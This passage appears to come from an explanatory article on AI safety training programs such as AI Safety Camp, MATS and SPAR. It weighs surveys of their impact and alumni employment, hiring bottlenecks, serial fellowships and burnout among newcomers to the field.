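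Linsefors disclosed that one participant in the previous edition regretted joining, because they could have learned more by spending the time on other things. She took this seriously but weighed it against the many alumni who had told her how useful the camp was. Alumni who stay in the field are much more likely to run into an organiser than those who left, so her impression is probably too favourable. Newcomers are also least able to tell a good project plan from a bad one, so "participants are adults" is a weaker defence of the camp than it would be of a program full of experienced researchers.

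### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers had also paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, to estimate the camp's impact. Sam Holton led the work and tried to count the people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp.

Arb surveyed AI Safety Camp alumni and received 24 replies. About 249 people had taken part in the camp over the years. Four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had encouraged them in a direction they were already going. Because satisfied alumni may be more likely to answer, Holton also made the extreme assumption that the camp had influenced nobody who didn't reply. This lowered the share of participants for whom it was pivotal from 17% to 1.6%.

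For a better estimate, Arb traced the publications of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online. Of these, 21 had first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Holton excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety. He put the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

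A camp of 100 participants that produces five to ten new researchers on a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 spends between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. The organisers quoted the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people training themselves averaged $53,000 a year.

The camp looks cheap on these numbers, but they leave out the participants' time. If each person gives about a hundred unpaid hours, the camp uses 1,000 to 2,000 hours of volunteers' time for every new researcher. That may still be worthwhile, because the other participants benefit too. In the survey, 14 of 20 people had listed their camp project on later applications, and the median respondent had since been in touch with five others from the camp. The few complaints were about failed projects and badly organised teams.

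A bigger weakness is that Arb had no comparison group. People who apply to a safety research camp are already interested in the subject, so some of the eight would surely have published anyway. With only eight cases, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. On the other hand, tracing publications misses people who went into policy or do unpublished work at a company. Kwa objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people produce most of the valuable research and ten average researchers may matter less than one exceptional one.

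Kwa and others also distrusted Arb's assessment, which the camp had paid for. One commenter argued that people can very rarely publish something strongly negative about whoever is paying them, even under a one-off contract, since Arb would want other clients. Ellen agreed that readers should take the result "with a grain of salt". Arb had tried to limit the conflict of interest by giving the work to Holton, who had no ties to the camp, but both of Arb's directors were camp alumni and the organisers could comment on a draft.

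One of those directors, Gavin Leech, appears in the results as the typical example of a survey respondent for whom the camp was pivotal. The most successful example is Bushnaq. The survey and the testimony in the funding dispute partly rest on the same person's story, so they don't count as two separate confirmations. The estimate from 101 careers is more useful because it didn't depend on who chose to reply.

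### The camp since 2024

The ninth edition finished with 159 participants, the most the camp had ever had, and only two staff. According to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the fundraiser brought in just enough to pay Ellen and Linsefors for one more round. The tenth edition ran in early 2025.

The same argument resumed when the camp raised money for its 11th edition. A critic whom others in the thread called Oliver, almost certainly Habryka, said this time that his main reason for not supporting the camp was Ellen himself, because he found Ellen's arguments about AI incomprehensible. He had also heard from several people who hesitated to apply for that reason. Linsefors replied that Ellen had so far not accepted any project she would have rejected. Ellen thought his critics were dismissing an argument they hadn't examined.

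Bushnaq donated to the camp again. On his Manifund page, he is now a little more cautious about its effect on him, saying that without it he would likely have entered the field at least a year later, and plausibly not at all. He can't say which, and the camp's effect would be much larger in the second case.

Linsefors planned to take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*. Ellen kept charge of the projects that aim to stop or pause AI, and Robert, a newer organiser, took charge of the technical and conceptual ones. The 11th edition went ahead. Leklem, one of its team members, says it helped push him to leave a US government career in national security and work on AI safety full-time.

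AI Safety Camp set out to raise $126,000 for the basic costs of a 12th edition, and another $54,000 for longer-term planning and an extra organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match donations until the end of March 2026. The organisers plan to examine the assumptions behind projects more rigorously when people apply, which is a sensible response to Habryka's complaint about quality. But they also want to incubate more work on slowing down AI, the part of the camp that worried Barnett.

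## Finding work afterwards

In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Kane tells newcomers not to look for a job during the main MATS program. He estimates that applications and interview preparation would take at least a day a week. He thinks someone without a research record should spend that time on the project, because good work earns a strong reference from the mentor. He also doubts that starting a job up to three months sooner makes much difference. Fellows can apply during the paid extension instead, and MATS is happy for them to leave it early if they find full-time work.

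A reader asked whether people from outside the San Francisco Bay Area should take more advantage of the community there, since the extension would give them time to finish their research. Kane replied that he had tried to meet every fellow in Berkeley. He recommends getting to know other researchers as friends and possible collaborators, but not going to events in the hope of meeting an employer. The outside events he went to were fun but led to nothing significant.

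Kane makes an exception for established researchers whose CVs would gain little from the mentor's reference. They can probably look for jobs during the program, though he wonders why they would do MATS.

He had not yet looked for a job when he wrote this. He guesses that 10% to 15% of his cohort received offers during the program or shortly afterwards, so waiting wasn't the only way to succeed. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. Thirty-two named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. This is no evidence that references matter more than contacts, although many of the contacts may be the fellow researchers Kane wants people to meet.

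His advice is riskier for the roughly one in four fellows who don't continue into the extension. Kane suspects that MATS designed the extension to stop people from running short of rent money and taking the first well-paid job making AI more capable. A fellow with neither the extension nor savings is in that position, and hiring can be slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), an article based on interviews with people changing careers and with employers, describes one applicant who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A fellow with no savings should probably start a few applications before the program ends, but leave enough time for the project, which also helps decide who gets an extension.

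Participants in SPAR and AI Safety Camp are under less pressure because they can keep an existing job while they look for a new one.

### How Chua and Bailey fared

Before MATS, Chua applied for jobs in AI alignment and every organisation rejected him. He passed the CV screen at a few of them, so he doesn't think a published paper is essential. But he believes his paper shows he can do research and improves his chances of becoming a research engineer, though he was writing before he knew whether it had helped.

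Bailey looked for work in evaluations once governments and AI companies had begun to take them seriously. According to *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, his application to Apollo Research got much further than any he had made earlier that year, but Apollo turned him down. He then applied to the British government's AI task force, which he hadn't considered at first, and it hired him. He prepared to give up his apartment in Australia and most of his belongings to move to London.

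Bailey's software experience helped, and so did the timing. The government had committed £100 million to the task force, creating a large new employer in his field just as he was looking for work. He concludes that it is probably too early to give up after a first failure. That seems right, but a year earlier, someone with the same skills and persistence could have searched for much longer.

### How many stay in the field

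In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay traced 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance through their LinkedIn profiles. The nine included MATS, with 218 of the alumni, but not SPAR or AI Safety Camp. Roughly 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

Clay calls the 80% "directional", meaning that it should be roughly right but shouldn't be relied on. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and deciding himself which jobs counted. When a surprised reader asked for his definition, he said he didn't have a formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". Another reader asked how many alumni had gone to the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay estimated about 30, or 4.5%, not counting those on safety teams.

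Clay's LinkedIn data probably overstate the share of fellows who go on to work in AI safety. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship there, and someone hoping for a job in AI safety has more reason to mention it than someone who has gone back to ordinary software engineering. Like Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, the data have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship. Clay would like to measure this but doesn't yet know how.

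MATS reports the same percentage. In the call for Kane's cohort, MATS said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. In its summer 2026 call, it gave about 80% for alumni in general, but in the autumn 2026 call the figure again covered only those who graduated before 2025. Applicants can't tell from this figure how the 2025 and 2026 cohorts have done.

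In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, Weronika Żurek is cautious about applying the 80% figure to other programs. MATS is prestigious and may place people in jobs more easily, and Żurek expects short or remote fellowships to keep fewer participants in the field. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are both short and remote.

### What the MATS surveys add

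In an older but more detailed survey from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, 46% of those it could have reached. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which often means living on grants. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, the combined share would fall from 78% to about 36%. The true share is presumably between those figures, and closer to 78% if being busy was the main reason people didn't reply.

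Slightly more than half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Most alumni gave MATS some credit for their progress, but the survey also recorded complaints. One alum said they might have become a better engineer by staying in an ordinary machine-learning job. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

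The results look worse for the 2024 extension. Of the 18 fellows who replied to MATS about five months after the extension ended, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs and three had no paid work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical role outside safety.

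Their mentors had been more hopeful. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes a survey from the main program that preceded this extension, in which mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. The mentors may have judged the fellows' ability correctly but overestimated how many jobs there were, though the small number of replies makes it hard to say. MATS put part of the blame on how it had prepared fellows for the job market, noting that some had no backup when their first plan failed. It proposed more career coaching and earlier help for people at risk, including those with visa problems.

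The employment figures published from the 2025 survey contradict each other, so they don't settle how later cohorts were doing. In the unsigned analysis of MATS data, a table puts 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, while the text gives 50% to more than 80%. The table also puts every respondent from one recent cohort at a leading AI company. Even if the figures were consistent, they would be an upper limit, because the survey is biased towards successful alumni.

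### One fellowship after another

Clay found that 72 of the 647 alumni, or 11.1%, went on to another fellowship. He thought this was inefficient, because the programs he had chosen could all lead directly to a job and none was meant to be much more senior than the rest. MATS alumni were more likely to have done another fellowship before (15.1%) than after (6.9%), while alumni of ERA, another research fellowship, were more likely to do one after (20.2%) than before (9.5%). Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. The real numbers are probably higher, since people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

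One reader of Clay's post saw nothing wrong with this, because a fellowship gives people money and mentoring during a career change, and some need six months of that rather than three. Mikhail's route of several programs in a row takes even longer. In *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, he puts the median career change at a year or more.

Zsolt Kelly Bene, an outside commentator on the field, describes a "gig economy". Bene compares the fellows to postdocs, who move between temporary university jobs after a PhD, though postdocs usually have funding for years and fellows for months. On this view, MATS's 80% could include many people going from an extension to a grant to another fellowship. Bene could not find a census that separates permanent from temporary jobs, so the claim is hard to test.

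Clay's numbers give Bene limited support. If only about one in nine alumni did another fellowship, most were not moving from one fellowship to another among the programs Clay tracked. But Clay didn't count extensions or independent grants as further fellowships, and the 2024 surveys show that many alumni depended on grants. Mikhail's route is reasonable for someone who learns something new at each stage, but less so for someone who could already do the job and is waiting for an offer.

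There seem to be too few jobs for juniors. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, which is about as many as already work in the field full-time, according to the low end of Kidd's estimate. Some fellowships are short and some people will do two, so the field doesn't need that many new jobs, but the gap is still large. Żurek blames a lack of senior researchers. Newcomers need supervision, and organisations without enough supervisors look for people who can work alone. Improvements in AI may also be reducing the need for junior staff.

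Others blame a lack of money. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that training people faster won't create senior jobs if there is no money to pay for them. Yet *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes jobs that stay unfilled for months, including at organisations with plenty of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates a round who immediately looked qualified. Some employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person, and more funding alone would not change that. The applicants interviewed for the article averaged 15 years' experience in other fields, so its findings apply more to career changers than to recent MATS graduates.

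### Skipping the programs

Some writers think newcomers should spend less time trying to get into programs. One began a full-time career change in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications for jobs and fellowships. This writer now advises people to choose a risk they want to reduce, find people already working on it, and offer them specific help for free. Another applicant, rejected by almost every program, turned an idea from a SPAR selection task into a paper at a NeurIPS workshop, a small event attached to a major machine-learning conference.

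A different forum writer, who teaches an introductory AI safety course, advises beginners not to attempt a first paper alone. The writer estimates that the work four people put into a typical NeurIPS paper would take one person about six months full-time. A program also provides a mentor who can choose a solvable problem and notice early when an approach won't work.

Neither these three nor Mikhail say they have completed MATS, SPAR or AI Safety Camp, so this is mostly an argument between people who haven't compared the options themselves. Kane has done MATS, and came away thinking that serious research needs funding and a network. A former AI Safety Camp project lead took a middle position on volunteering. This person can't give up paid work and does projects part-time, but still applies for suitable jobs because 40 paid hours a week on AI safety would be better than a few spare ones.

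Starting without permission makes sense for small, inexpensive projects, but it is less convincing as a replacement for a program. The rejected applicant's paper grew from a SPAR mentor's idea, and several commenters pointed out that volunteering full-time requires savings. Someone with children or student debt may find a part-time program easier to afford than several months of unpaid work.

### Burnout and relationships

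Some evidence suggests strain among people who have entered the field, but little of it concerns alumni of these three programs. In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026), Julian Hazell reports survey results that the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg had described on a podcast. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 28% had interpersonal difficulties, and some 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and long-term strain was more common.

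Only about 80 people took part. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) points out that they were self-selected and that some worked on animal welfare or other causes. MATS or SPAR applicants therefore can't use the percentages to judge how likely burnout is.

Readers of Hazell's post disagreed about the cause. Bene suspected long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs, and pointed to similar figures among PhD students and postdocs. Another reader replied that AI safety has more money than academia, so similar rates of distress suggest that working on catastrophic risks is itself a burden. Bene answered that newcomers can lack secure jobs even in a well-funded field. The surveys of academics used different questions, so comparing the rates can't settle the disagreement. But insecurity is a plausible part of the explanation, and some alumni have described it directly.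 In the 2024 survey, one MATS alum called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that contacts made through the program had helped.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is by a SPAR mentor who spent summer 2026 at the Generator Residency, a different program in a Bay Area office shared by many AI safety organisations. The mentor saw a fair amount of burnout there. One resident arrived well connected and almost certain about changing careers, burned out quickly, and moved back towards a conventional path. Long hours didn't seem to fully explain the burnout. The resident already found it hard to keep work separate from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI over lunch, at home and at social events.

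The same mentor worries about how the work affects relationships with family, partners and old friends. A parent may accept that AI is dangerous and still think their child is crazy to drop out of university over it. The mentor planned a SPAR project for autumn 2026 to interview people in the field and, where possible, those close to them. If the first ten interviews suggest that most of these relationships are fine, the mentor expects to worry less.
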